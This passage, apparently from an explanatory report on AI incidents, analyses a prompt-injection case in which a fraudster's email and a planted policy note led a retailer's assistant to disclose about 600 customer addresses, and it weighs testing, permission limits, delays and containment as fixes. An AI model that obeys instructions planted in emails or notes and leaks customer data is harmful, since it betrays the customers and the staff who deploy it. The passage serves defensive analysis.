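Before switching the assistant back on, staff can send it the fraudster's email again, with variations. If it ignores the notice 300 times in a row, the email's true success rate could still be as high as 1%, so they should also change the controls. Only employees should be able to save policy notes, and the payment system should refuse a damage refund without a photograph. The mail server could also limit the assistant to replying to the sender of each email, which alone would have prevented all 600 disclosures.

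### What reversibility costs

The six agencies advise putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, and sometimes this has almost no downside. Railway's website already delayed deletions for 48 hours, and extending that delay to the API barely affects customers beyond using some storage. Holding small refunds overnight is also a minor inconvenience.

However, a compromise can be undone only for a limited time. The false note went unnoticed for longer than a 48-hour delay and a 14-day backup covered, and one that went unnoticed for more than 90 days would outlast the log too. Organisations tend to set these periods by the price of storage. They would do better to start from how long their staff take to notice a subtle error, which they can measure by planting a harmless one.

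For disclosures, containment has to come first, because no rollback makes an address private again. Containment is also where the agencies' advice is most burdensome to follow. Suppose the rule against writing to anyone but the sender leaves employees to write ten messages a day to couriers and suppliers, at three minutes each. That would take about 180 hours a year, compared with the 50 hours that staff spent reviewing conversations after the attack. The rule would save as much staff time as it takes only if such attacks happened three or four times a year. The case for it therefore depends on how much the retailer thinks it owes the 600 customers whose addresses it would otherwise disclose.
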